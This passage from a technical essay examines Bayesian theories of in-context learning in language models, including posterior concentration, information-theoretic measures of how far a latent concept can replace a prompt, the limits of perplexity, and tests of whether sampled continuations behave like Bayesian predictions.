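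On LAMBADA, a task in which the model completes a passage, GPT-3 got 69.8 per cent right with five short examples and 70.7 with five examples about twice as long. Repeating the short examples to match the longer length gave 69.6, while ten different short examples gave 71.4. The 0.9-point gain from longer examples fits the theory, in which longer examples help, but it is small and could have other explanations.

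### Optimal answers without a concentrated posterior

In the theorem of Xie and colleagues, the posterior concentrates completely only in the limit. Theorem 2.3 of Wang and colleagues compares an in-context classifier, which picks the most probable answer given the prompt, with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the most probable answer given the true task. The in-context classifier never has a lower error rate, and the error rates are equal only if the posterior concentrates completely, with probability exactly 1 on the correct concept for every test input.

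The inequality is correct, but the "only if" is not. After "aab" in the two-letter language, the posterior for concept A is only 0.9, yet the in-context classifier chooses "a", as would someone who knew that the concept was A. If A is the true concept, both make the same number of errors. Their choices match whenever the posterior for A is above one half.

In their proof, Wang and colleagues observe that the in-context classifier reaches the minimum error rate when it makes the same choices as the optimal classifier. They then assert, without giving an argument, that this happens only when the posterior is 1.

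The closer the top two answers are, the more the posterior must concentrate on the correct concept. Let w be the posterior probability of the correct concept, and let Δ again be the margin of its best answer over the runner-up. In the worst case, the other concepts' combined weight of 1 − w all goes to the runner-up. The best answer still wins if w × Δ is greater than 1 − w, so w must exceed 1/(1 + Δ). This threshold is 0.56 for a margin of 0.8 and 0.95 for a margin of 0.05. Matching every probability is harder than matching only the top answer.

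Sometimes a model can predict correctly even if the posterior gives the correct concept no weight. For example, "label film reviews" and "label restaurant reviews" could give the same label to every film review, in which case the predicted labels for film reviews would be the same whichever concept the posterior favoured.

The weaker requirement is compatible with Wang and colleagues' claim that a finite number of well-chosen demonstrations can make in-context learning optimal. Taken literally, their theorem would rule this out if every concept gives every prompt at least a tiny probability, because no finite prompt could then bring the posterior to exactly 1.

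### Other routes to the same conclusion

Hidden Markov models describe English poorly, so other researchers have looked for more plausible assumptions. In *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Jiang (2023) assumes that people rarely write very ambiguous messages, since otherwise they couldn't communicate. Jiang calls the latent concept an intention. A message has ambiguity ε if the posterior probability of the writer's intention is at least 1 − ε. Programming languages have zero ambiguity because each program performs one definite computation.

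If a model matches the true distribution of the language, its prediction after a single message is within ε of the prediction given the true intention, where ε is the message's ambiguity. For a prompt with several examples, Jiang bounds the error by multiplying the ambiguities of the instruction, the examples and the test input. With five examples and an ambiguity of 0.1 for each of these seven parts, the bound would be one in ten million.

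This product rule is only approximate. Suppose two intentions are equally likely, and each of two messages has an ambiguity of 0.4. Each message alone makes the true intention 1.5 times as likely as the other, so both together make it 2.25 times as likely. The remaining ambiguity is 0.31, but the product rule gives 0.16. The rule is nearly exact when each message has an ambiguity of 0.01.

The rule can also fail when the ambiguities are small. Suppose an intention has a prior probability of 0.9 and the messages are equally likely under all intentions. The ambiguity is then 0.1 after one message and still 0.1 after two, but the rule gives 0.01 after two. The proof wrongly treats the messages as independent, when they share an intention and are independent only once it is known. The error shrinks exponentially only if each example adds new evidence, which the distinguishability condition of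 Xie and colleagues guarantees.

Jiang tested the theory on a small transformer and an artificial language with six intentions. In the unambiguous version, each intention had three letters of its own, and the model's predictions stayed close to the true distribution however many messages the prompt contained. Adding random letters made the predictions worse, but more messages with the same intention reduced the error. The results agree with the theory, though telling six intentions apart by their letters is much easier than recognising a task in ordinary text.

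Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, ask how many examples are enough. They use the standard of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which a learner must come within a chosen distance of the lowest possible error rate, with a chosen probability. They prove that the required number of examples grows only polynomially as these targets become stricter. Their proof covers many kinds of mixtures, including mixtures of hidden Markov models, and allows for a model that has learned the training distribution imperfectly.

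The likelihood of a wrong task relative to the right one falls exponentially with the number of examples. This holds even when the labels are randomly flipped, because the inputs alone can identify the task.

Wies and colleagues call their assumptions mild, but one of them seems strong. They assume that the text before a line break and the text after it are roughly independent once the task is known, and a constant c₁ between 0 and 1 measures how closely this holds. Their main theorem requires the best label to lead the others by at least 4 × (1 − c₁²). No lead can exceed 1, so c₁ must be at least 0.87, which means that reading one paragraph can change the probability of the next by only about 15 per cent. In a real biography, a paragraph about Marie Curie makes it far more likely that the next paragraph mentions her.

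The tasks must also be very easy to tell apart. Every character needs a minimum probability in every context, and with 100 characters this minimum has to be below 0.01. For their central lemma, Wies and colleagues require a KL divergence of more than eight times the logarithm of the inverse of this minimum. On average, each example would then have to favour the right task by a factor of more than 10^16. The main theorem omits the multiplier of eight, which lowers the factor to 100, but its proof relies on the lemma. Two similar tasks, such as labelling reviews as positive or negative and labelling them as happy or sad, might not meet even the lower threshold when the inputs are alike.

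According to Jiang's summary, Hahn and Goyal (2023) instead attribute these abilities to the recombination of compositional structures in natural language in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*. On this view, the task in a prompt need not match any one concept from training. It could be a new combination of familiar operations, such as reversing a list and then translating it. Xie and colleagues suggest a similar possible extension of their theory. If a concept had separate semantic and syntactic parts, a model that had learned general operations such as copying and reordering might handle pairings of these parts that it had never seen.

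### Tasks absent from the training data

The fourth assumption in the table, that θ* is one of the training concepts, is called well-specification. If it fails, Bayesian updating cannot identify the correct concept. Suppose "a" has a probability of 0.6, but the only available concepts give it 0.9 or 0.1. As the prompt grows, the posterior concentrates on the concept with 0.9, which is closer to 0.6. The prediction for "a" then approaches 0.9 instead of 0.6, and more examples reinforce this error.

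Models fail on new concepts in GINC, as one would expect if they were limited to their training concepts. But larger models can apparently learn some tasks that were not in their training data, and Wies and colleagues leave extending their theory to such tasks as an open question.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied the question in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* using linear regression, where each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus some noise. Each task was one set of weights. The researchers trained transformers on different numbers of tasks and tested them on new ones. With few training tasks, the transformers behaved like a Bayesian predictor limited to those tasks and failed on new ones. Above a certain number of training tasks, they behaved more like ridge regression, a standard method that can fit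 any set of weights but favours small ones, and could solve new tasks.

"Non-Bayesian" here means that these transformers' predictions differed from those of the best predictor for their training tasks. Ridge regression is also Bayesian, but its prior covers all possible weights. So the result is evidence against the idea that a model chooses from a list of training tasks, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it infers a latent variable.

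*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives a later account of both kinds of behaviour. It describes a transformer's predictions as a weighted average of two Bayesian predictors, a memorising one whose prior contains only the training tasks and a general one whose prior covers the whole distribution those tasks came from. The weights change during training and depend on how well each predictor fits the data and how complex it is. The memorising predictor becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows, which shifts weight towards the general one. With enough further training, though, a model can move from the general predictor to the memorising one.

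A small summary can still replace the examples for the general predictor, ridge regression. It uses the examples only through sums of products of their inputs and outputs. With eight inputs per example, there are 44 such sums, no matter how many examples the prompt contains.

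## Measuring how nearly a concept suffices

For ridge regression, 44 sums can replace the examples without any loss. Most summaries of a prompt lose something, and we can measure how much with information theory.

### Mutual information and KL divergence

The mutual information between X and Y, written I(Y;X), is how much access to X reduces the lowest average log loss that a predictor of Y can achieve. It is zero when X and Y are independent.

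KL divergence, which the distinguishability condition used to compare concepts, is also a difference in log loss. When tokens come from a distribution P, KL(P‖Q) is the average extra log loss from predicting them with Q instead of P.

For three-token prompts in the language of "a"s and "b"s, the best prediction for the next token without the prompt is 0.5 for each letter, which gives an average log loss of 0.693 nats. With the prompt, the average loss falls to 0.366 nats, so the prompt carries 0.327 nats of information about the next token.

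### Splitting the prompt's information

Let X be the prompt, Y the next token and S a summary computed from X. The chain rule for mutual information adds up what X and S together reveal about Y, and the total is the same in either order:

I(Y; X, S) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;S|X)

I(Y; X, S) = I(Y;S) + I(Y;X|S)

Anyone who has the prompt can compute the summary, so I(Y;S|X) is zero. Therefore

I(Y;X) = I(Y;S) + I(Y;X|S)

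The last term measures how much the prompt still helps predict Y once the summary is known. It equals H(Y|S) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|S) and H(Y|X) are the average log losses of the best predictors that see S and X. This excess log loss is zero exactly when S is a predictive sufficient statistic.

The ratio I(Y;S) / I(Y;X) is the share of the prompt's predictive information that passes through the summary. It turns "mainly" into a number. For three-token prompts in the two-letter language, with all quantities in nats:

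| Summary S | Size, I(S;X) | Excess log loss, I(Y;X\|S) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.327 | 0% |
| The last token | 0.693 | 0.105 | 68% |
| The more frequent letter | 0.693 | 0.005 | 98% |
| The difference d between the counts | 1.276 | 0 | 100% |
| The whole prompt | 1.573 | 0 | 100% |

The more frequent letter identifies the more probable concept, so 98 per cent of these prompts' effect comes through their most probable concept. The last token takes up just as much space but preserves far less of that effect.

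The share is only meaningful if S is a function of the prompt. The true concept is not, and using it as S gives 0.368 / 0.327, or 113 per cent, because the concept contains information about the next token that the prompt lacks. The share also depends on which prompts are common. In longer prompts, the more frequent letter would identify the concept more reliably, and its share would be above 98 per cent.

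### Lost information and misused information

A real predictor may use its summary badly. Chedid separates this problem from loss of information with a formula that he credits to Silva and colleagues (2024). Let p_X be the best prediction from the whole prompt, p_S the best prediction from the summary, and q the prediction that the model actually makes from the summary. Then

average KL(p_X‖q) = I(Y;X|S) + average KL(p_S‖q)

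The formula follows from writing log(p_X/q) as log(p_X/p_S) + log(p_S/q) and averaging each term. The first average is the information that the summary lost. The second is the error of the prediction head, the part of the network that turns the summary into probabilities.

In Chedid's example, two equally common contexts share a summary. One context gives two tokens the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the other reverses them. The best prediction from the summary is 0.5 for each token, and its average log loss is 0.368 nats higher than that of the best prediction from the context. If the head outputs 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the loss rises by another 0.020 nats. Better training of the head could remove only the 0.020 nats, because everything after the summary receives the same input for both contexts.

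The same split applies to the two-letter language. Someone who knows only the more frequent letter of a three-token prompt should give that letter a probability of 0.878 of coming next. Treating the more likely concept as certain raises this to 0.9. Keeping only the more frequent letter loses 0.0053 nats, and treating the concept as certain loses another 0.0026, a third of the total.

A poor head can therefore produce a high loss even when the summary completely determines the answer, as *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) points out. But neither term can be negative, so a small total excess guarantees that the summary lost little. Ordinary log loss also includes the uncertainty about the next token that remains even given the full prompt, which belongs to neither term. In one of that paper's examples, the input lacks a needed bit, so even an encoder that preserves the input perfectly leaves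 one bit of uncertainty.

*Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) defines sufficiency relative to a family of heads. A representation is sufficient if some head in the family reaches the lowest loss that any representation would allow. But if the encoder is unrestricted, this definition still allows trivial concepts like "the next word is 'nor'". When the input determines the answer, the encoder can group inputs by answer, and the head only has to map each group to its answer.

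### A bound from the posterior

The weight of the posterior on its leading concept gives a simple guarantee. Suppose concept θ* has posterior probability 1 − δ, and the prompt adds nothing once the concept is known. The posterior predictive distribution is then

P(next | prompt) = (1 − δ) × P(next | θ*) + δ × R(next)

where R is the weighted average prediction of all the other concepts. Subtracting P(next | θ*) from both sides leaves

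P(next | prompt) − P(next | θ*) = δ × [R(next) − P(next | θ*)]

R and P(next | θ*) assign any event probabilities that differ by at most 1, so the left side is at most δ in absolute value. Predicting from θ* alone is therefore wrong by at most δ in total variation distance.

After "aab", concept A has posterior probability 0.9, so δ is 0.1. Predicting 0.90 for "a" instead of 0.82 gives an error of 0.08, within the bound of 0.10. The error would reach the bound only if the two concepts never produced the same token. The expected log loss increases by 0.82 × ln(0.82/0.90) + 0.18 × ln(0.18/0.10), or about 0.029 nats.

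No similar bound exists for log loss. If concept A gave "b" a probability of zero, the expected log loss of trusting A would be infinite no matter how small δ was, because concept B could still produce a "b". But a small log loss does guarantee a small total variation. Pinsker's inequality, which Chedid uses to trace errors through attention, limits total variation to the square root of half the KL divergence, so a divergence of 0.029 nats limits it to about 0.12.

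The bound also assumes that the prediction no longer depends on the prompt once the concept is known. A model can be practically certain that the passcode prompt is a set of staff notes, but that only justifies replacing P(next | prompt) with P(next | θ*, prompt), which is still conditioned on the prompt. So proofs that the posterior concentrates, such as the one by Xie and colleagues, don't by themselves show that a concept can replace the prompt.

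### Adding up errors over a continuation

A continuation has many tokens, and the chain rule extends to KL divergence:

KL for the whole continuation = sum over its tokens of the average KL at that token

At each position, both predictors condition on the continuation so far. If a summary loses 0.01 nats at every token, it loses 5 nats over 500 tokens, and the predictor that uses it gives the true text a probability about 148 times too small on a geometric average. Pinsker's inequality is uninformative at 5 nats, because its bound on total variation already reaches the maximum of 1 at a KL divergence of 2 nats.

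Per-token errors don't have to stay constant. Suppose two people predict what follows "aab". One commits to concept A and always gives "a" a probability of 0.9. The other forgets the prompt, starts again from even odds and updates on each new token. Their average excess losses, in nats, are:

| Token of the continuation | Commits to concept A | Forgets the prompt but keeps updating |
|---|---|---|
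| 1 | 0.029 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.135 | 0.042 |
| Limit for late tokens | 0.176 | 0 |
| Total over 100 tokens | 17.3 | 0.37 |

The predictor that commits to A does much better than the forgetful predictor at the first token but far worse over a long continuation. In one case out of ten the concept is B, and the committed predictor ignores the evidence for B that each new token adds. The forgetful predictor recovers because the continuation reveals the same concept that the prompt did. Its total error is at most 0.368 nats, the KL divergence between the posterior it lost (0.9 and 0.1) and the even odds it started from.

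The committed predictor looks better under total variation than under log loss. The bound holds for whole continuations as well as for single tokens, so the predictor's distribution over 100-token continuations is still within 0.10 of the correct one. Nine times in ten it has the right concept and its probabilities are correct. In the remaining cases they are badly wrong, and log loss penalises this much more heavily than total variation does.

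Keeping the less likely concept in the average adds little loss by comparison. After "aab", a predictor that averages over both concepts gives every continuation at least 0.9 times the probability that concept A gives it. If A is the true concept, averaging therefore adds at most ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats, to the total loss over a continuation of any length. Chedid describes the same property in Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that averages over all computer programs and favours shorter ones. It gives every text at least a fixed fraction of its true probability, which limits the total excess loss however long the text becomes.

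Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, give a general reason for later errors to shrink. If a predictor has lost information about the past and predicts a token poorly, that token must carry some of the missing information, which can improve later predictions. They prove that a predictor using only the last ℓ tokens can have an average excess loss of at most I/ℓ per token, where I is the mutual information between the past and the future. In a hidden Markov model with 1,000 states, I is at most 6.9 nats, so a window of 70 tokens is enough to keep the average excess below 0.1 nats, however far back the dependencies reach.

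Natural text may not have such a fixed limit. According to *L²M* (2025), the mutual information between the two halves of a text grows as a power of its length, and a model's memory of the past must grow at least as fast to capture it all. This makes it doubtful that a concept of fixed size could replace ever longer prompts. Mutual information is also only a lower bound on the memory needed. Sharan and colleagues note that for some distributions, a summary that preserves everything relevant to the future must be exponentially larger than the mutual information.

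Hong (2026) notes in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* that sufficiency for several tokens is a stronger condition than sufficiency for one. If the staff notes ended with a request to write "Code:" followed by the passcode, the next-token distribution would put nearly all its weight on "Code" for every possible passcode. That distribution would be a sufficient statistic for the next token, but it would contain none of the digits needed to predict later tokens.

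All these calculations assume that the continuation comes from the true process. But when a model generates text, its input includes its own earlier predictions, along with any mistakes in them.

### The information bottleneck

A larger summary can keep more predictive information, so choosing one involves a trade-off. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, expresses the trade-off as a quantity to minimise:

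I(S;X) − β × I(S;Y)

The first term measures the summary's size by how much it reveals about the prompt. The second rewards information about the next token, and β sets the relative weight of the two terms. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) uses a version that may be easier to interpret, which minimizes I(S;X) while keeping the excess log loss I(Y;X|S) at or below a chosen tolerance ε.

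Of the five summaries of three-token prompts, keeping nothing is best when β is below 2.2, the more frequent letter is best from 2.2 to about 109, and the difference d is best above that. The last token is never best because the more frequent letter has the same size and is more informative. The whole prompt is never best either, since d keeps all the predictive information in less space. Although β still has to be chosen, the most probable concept is therefore a good choice over a wide range of its values.

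At zero tolerance, the bottleneck selects the smallest summary that keeps all of the prompt's information about the target. If the target is only the next token, this summary is equivalent to the next-token distribution. Finding a summary closer to a task or topic therefore requires a broader target, such as the answers to many test inputs.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from the problem that two people can agree on every prediction while using different latent variables. They ask when one person's variable is certain to be a function of the other's. Their answer combines two conditions on a latent variable Λ and parts of the data X₁, X₂ and so on. Both conditions tolerate small errors:

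- **Mediation:** the parts are nearly independent once Λ is known. The error is the KL divergence from the true joint distribution to one in which the parts are exactly independent given Λ. With two parts, it equals I(X₁;X₂|Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each part alone nearly determines Λ. The error is the largest remaining uncertainty H(Λ|Xᵢ) for any part.

If X₁ is the prompt and X₂ the continuation, mediation is an approximate form of the strongest version of concept sufficiency, in which the prompt adds nothing once the concept is known. Redundancy means that a reader could identify the concept from the prompt alone, and also from the continuation alone. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. One example is the temperature of a gas, which can be determined from any sizeable chunk of the gas and explains what distant chunks have in common.

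Their main theorem concerns two latent variables. If one mediates with error ε_med and the other is redundant with error ε_red, then the uncertainty about the redundant variable, for someone who knows the mediator, is at most

ε_med + 2 × ε_red

Two natural latents with small errors therefore nearly determine each other, so it hardly matters which one an analyst uses. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists, or that a particular network represents one.

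Wentworth and Lorell's example uses two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. The bias mediates exactly between the batches. The median of the first batch, meaning its more frequent side, is nearly redundant because the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about this median. Tracking the errors separately for each batch lowers this bound to 0.058 bits.

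The guarantee can be extremely weak for short texts. In the two-letter language, the concept mediates exactly between a one-token prompt and a one-token continuation, but each token leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the concept. The theorem allows up to 0.94 bits of uncertainty about a concept that has only one bit to begin with. With three tokens on each side, the limit falls to 0.28 bits.

The result also depends on how we divide the text. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both people agree on the division. They note that the error bound gets worse with many parts, so they recommend grouping 1,000 rolls of a die into two batches of 500. If we divide the passcode notes into prompt and continuation, both parts contain the code, so the topic and the code together are a natural latent as long as the continuation also reveals the topic. If we instead divide the notes into the opening sentence,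 the page about deliveries, and the final sentence with its digits, a latent variable that includes the code fails redundancy by about 20 bits, because the deliveries page doesn't reveal the code, and one that omits the code fails mediation by the same amount. Including only some of the digits splits the error between the two conditions.

### Small averages and decisive tokens

Suppose a set of staff notes runs to 1,000 tokens and gives a six-digit passcode twice, and a summary preserves everything except the digits. Predicting from the summary instead of the full text adds ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, of loss when the code appears again, and none elsewhere. Averaged over the document, the excess loss is 0.014 nats per token, about half the excess from predicting 0.90 instead of 0.82 after "aab". If the earlier text reduces loss by 3 nats per token on average, the summary keeps 99.5 per cent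 of that text's predictive information, but a predictor that relies on the summary will get the code right only one time in a million.

Real evaluations have had the same problem. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) tested LLaMA2, which could read only 4,096 tokens at a time, on much longer texts. The model achieved good perplexity without access to anything further back.

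Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a related result for copying strings of bits. The result covers transformers that always pick the most probable token and encode position with a method that meets a technical condition, as most common methods do. If such a model copies every prefix of some infinite string correctly and with complete certainty, it copies some other strings wrongly while its average log loss on them approaches zero. They tested this on a small transformer and on Gemma 3 4B, using a string of 0s and the same string with a 1 at the end. As the strings grew longer, the models' predictions for the two became more alike, and the probability of the final 1 collapsed. The average losses also converged, though Gemma's results were noisy because it sometimes predicted the end of the line or of its turn too early.

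Looking at single tokens doesn't entirely solve the problem, because log loss mixes accuracy with confidence. A predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time and always 99.9 per cent confident has an average loss of 0.692 nats. One that is right 60 per cent of the time and always 60 per cent confident has a lower loss, 0.673, although it makes four times as many mistakes. Anyone comparing a summary with the full prompt should therefore check the answers as well as the loss.

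Sharan and colleagues regard their theorem as partly a negative result, because a predictor with a short memory can have a low average error and still miss what matters in a story. They suggest scoring only selected positions, or giving more weight to uncommon tokens. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (2024) develops the first idea into a measure called LongPPL. It compares a reference model's loss on each token given the full context with its loss given only a short stretch of that context, and averages over the tokens where the full context clearly helps, which make up a small part of ordinary text. On LongEval, a test with known answers, the method identified the answer tokens with up to 98.2 per cent accuracy.

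LongPPL can miss decisive tokens too. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes it as also discarding tokens that remain hard to predict with the full context, so a decisive token that the reference model can't predict would not count. That paper skips texts with fewer than ten selected tokens because their scores are unstable, which could easily exclude a note with a single passcode. In the staff notes, though, the relevant tokens are obviously the passcode digits. When only those are scored, the summary doesn't help a predictor that already expects a six-digit code, and the share it keeps falls from 99.5 per cent to zero.

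## How generated tokens change the inferred concept

A language model adds each token it generates to the context and processes it in the same way as the prompt, so the next prediction depends on that token too. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) gives a Bayesian description of in-context learning in which the weights of the latent concepts depend on every token so far. The formula doesn't distinguish the user's tokens from the model's, so both count as evidence.

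### Sampling in the two-letter language

After "aab", the posterior probability of concept A is 0.9, and the next token is "a" with probability 0.82. Suppose the model samples that token and adds it to the context. The probability of another "a" then rises to 0.89 if the token was "a" and drops to 0.50 if it was "b". Averaged over the two outcomes, the prediction hasn't moved:

0.82 × 0.89 + 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.82

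The posterior for A doesn't change on average either. It rises to 0.988 after an "a" and falls to 0.5 after a "b", but the weighted average is still 0.90.

The probabilities do change within individual runs, however. Two "a"s in a row have a probability of 0.82 × 0.89 = 0.730, compared with 0.82² = 0.672 if the tokens were independent. The first "a" makes the second more likely because both come from the same concept. Averaging over the concepts directly gives the same answer, 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.730.

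Sampling one token at a time is therefore equivalent to drawing a concept once, with probability 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, then drawing the whole continuation from it. About nine in ten long runs settle on A and contain roughly 90 per cent "a"s. The others settle on B and contain roughly 10 per cent. The average proportion of "a"s over all runs is 82 per cent, but hardly any long run has a proportion close to that average.

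Generated tokens are not evidence about where the prompt came from, so a prediction late in a run can be very confident even though we have learned nothing new about the prompt. If A had produced both the prompt and the next token, the posterior for A would rise on average from 0.90 to 0.94. When the model supplies the token, the average stays at 0.90, and a run that ends up practically certain of B does so only because of its own earlier samples. This is the right behaviour for writing text, since a continuation should fit its own beginning as well as the prompt.

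### Greedy decoding and temperature

The average stays at 0.82 only if the model samples from its own distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. After "aab" it picks "a" every time, so the prediction climbs from 0.82 to 0.890, then 0.899, and approaches 0.90. No run converges to B. The output doesn't look like text from A either, because A should produce a "b" about once every ten tokens and would produce 100 "a"s in a row less than three times in 100,000 attempts.

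A temperature setting raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 favour the likelier token, and temperatures above 1 make the choice more even. After "aab", the options compare as follows:

| Decoding rule | Chance of picking "a" | Average prediction for "a" one token later |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
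| Temperature 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0.89 |

All four rows use the same updating rule and differ only in how the token is chosen. A low temperature therefore removes unlikely tokens and also biases the evidence used to infer the concept that all later tokens depend on.

Bigelow and colleagues consider another way the average prediction could drift as a model generates tokens. In what they call model selection, the model uses only the most probable concept instead of averaging over all of them. After "aab", such a model would give "a" a probability of 0.90. If it sampled from that prediction and averaged the predictions of tied concepts, its average prediction one token later would be 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.86. This average would drift even at a temperature of 1.

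Bigelow and colleagues tested which kind of model GPT-3.5 resembles by giving it sequences that repeated a pattern such as heads, tails, tails. They added up the probabilities of the 3 six-flip continuations, out of 64 possible, that kept to the pattern. With little context the output looked random, but with enough context GPT-3.5 switched sharply to repeating the pattern. The researchers take the sharp switch as a sign of model selection, but I think averaging could produce it too. If the only options are a fair coin and a fixed pattern, each matching flip doubles the odds of the pattern, so its posterior probability rises from 10 to 90 per cent in fewer than seven flips.

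### Same next token, different continuation

Two prompts can give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later tokens, as with the request to write "Code:" and a passcode. This can also happen in the two-letter language if we add a third concept, a fair coin called C, and give all three concepts equal prior probability. The prompt "ab" and a prompt that repeats "ab" ten times each contain equal numbers of "a"s and "b"s, so after either prompt, the probability that the next letter is "a" is exactly 0.50.

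After the short prompt, A and B together still account for 42 per cent of the posterior. If the next token is "a", the posterior shifts towards A, and the probability of another "a" rises to 0.63. After the long prompt, nearly all the weight is on the fair coin, and the probability of "a" stays at 0.50 whatever comes next. Ten "a"s in a row have a probability of 7.4 per cent after the short prompt and 0.1 per cent after the long one. The posterior over the three concepts is therefore sufficient to predict both the next token and the continuation, while the probability of 0.50 is sufficient only for the next token.

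This also means that we can use a model's continuations to estimate a posterior that we can't recover from its next-token predictions. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) generates many long continuations of one prompt and computes a statistic for each, such as the fraction of ones. If each continuation behaves like draws from a single concept, the distribution of this statistic across continuations approximates the posterior. In the original two-letter language, long continuations of "aab" would form two clusters, one about nine times as large as the other. We couldn't infer these clusters from the single prediction of 0.82.

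Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to small transformers they had trained on data with a known latent variable. They trained one on coin flips in which every bias was equally likely. For a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the posterior recovered from its continuations closely matched the correct one. In another task, which used draws from urns containing 12 symbols, the recovered posteriors showed the same change from memorising to a general method that Raventós and colleagues had found in regression. The next-token predictions at the same prompt length did not show this change.

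The method gave less clear results for linear regression. On prompts from new tasks, the recovered posterior matched neither the memorising predictor nor the general one. The model may differ from both, or the method may have failed, and Aswadi and colleagues can't tell which. The method requires generated data to behave, at least eventually, like exchangeable data. They say it is unknown whether the method would work on large language models.

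### The martingale test

A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. The 0.82 in the two-letter example is one, as long as the model samples from its own distribution. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use this as a test. For a list of items, they require that

P(item n+1 = z | first n items) = P(item n+k = z | first n items)

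for every possible value z and every k. Any model that generates one item at a time already satisfies part of this, because its prediction for item n+2 is automatically the average of its predictions after each possible item n+1. The test is whether this average also equals the prediction for item n+1.

English text fails the test because "York" is likely as the first word after "New" but not as the second. The test only makes sense for exchangeable lists, meaning lists whose order carries no information, and every Bayesian predictor passes it on those.

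Falck and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. Suppose a company asks a language model to generate the other 50 results, then uses the completed data to decide whether to continue the trial. The generated results contain no new information, so on average they shouldn't change the prediction for a real patient. Falck and colleagues call such a change an "introspective hallucination".

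The researchers use two checks. The first compares the average value in the first half of each generated sequence with the average in the second half. The second tests whether the relationship between two values depends on how far apart they are, which it shouldn't. In the two-letter language, for instance, the first and second generated tokens are both "a" with probability 0.730, and so are the first and tenth. For each check, the researchers calculate the range that would contain 95 per cent of results if a standard Bayesian model had generated the sequences.

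The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some of the experiments, GPT-4. The main results were:

| Data in the prompt | Values generated per run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 coin flips with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 25 | Most models within the Bayesian range; GPT-4 the main exception |
| The same | 100 | More frequent departures |
| 100 normally distributed numbers with mean −1 and variance 1 | 50 | Clear departures for every model except GPT-3.5 |
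| 80 patients, each with or without a symptom and a disease | 40 | Departures for both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

In a further test on coin flips, Falck and colleagues measured how fast a model's uncertainty about the coin's bias shrank as the prompt got longer. It shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to that rate.

The researchers expected models to depart from Bayesian prediction on long runs. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of doing so at each step, the chance of at least one departure is 22 per cent over 25 steps and 63 per cent over 100. They therefore relied mainly on short runs and removed outliers, so the failures on the normally distributed numbers are stronger evidence against Bayesian prediction than those on the long sequences of flips.

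Falck and colleagues tested whether the models treat these lists as exchangeable. They conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian, which is a broader claim. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin's bias might change during the sequence would also fail the test. The prompts did describe the values as independent draws, but Gupta and colleagues found that a prompt's description of a coin has little effect on some models' predictions. The models Falck and colleagues tested are also all several generations old.

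### Bayesian on average

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail these tests and ask how much the failures cost in log loss. Suppose the correct prediction is 0.82, and a model gives 0.75 when it reads the data in one order and 0.89 in another. The average over the two orders is exactly right, but each order on its own is wrong and costs an average of 0.018 nats. In general,

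average KL for a single order = KL for the averaged prediction + cost of using one order

The second term on the right is never negative, and it is zero if order has no effect.

With 256 symbols in the prompt, the excess loss of single predictions over the Bayesian ones was small:

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Two possible symbols | 0.020 bits | 0.011 bits |
| Four possible symbols | 0.039 bits | 0.022 bits |

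These figures include a small adjustment that keeps every symbol's probability above zero. On a harder task, predicting the next digit in a linear regression, the 7B model still lost 0.131 bits after 100 pairs of numbers.

Any sensible method gives nearly the same answer after 256 symbols, so the small losses in the table are weak evidence of Bayesian updating. Short prompts are more informative. After only four binary symbols, the 7B model's predictions, averaged over orders, were 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the observed frequencies. This is consistent with the model starting from a prior rather than simply counting.

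The reply does not settle the question of drift on long runs, because Chlon and colleagues score predictions on sequences from a known random process, whereas Falck and colleagues let the models continue from their own samples. Small errors per token also add up over a run. At 0.011 to 0.020 bits per token, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.62 to 0.83 on the total variation distance over 100 tokens, so a model's long runs could still differ noticeably from a Bayesian's.

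### Repeated answers in newer models

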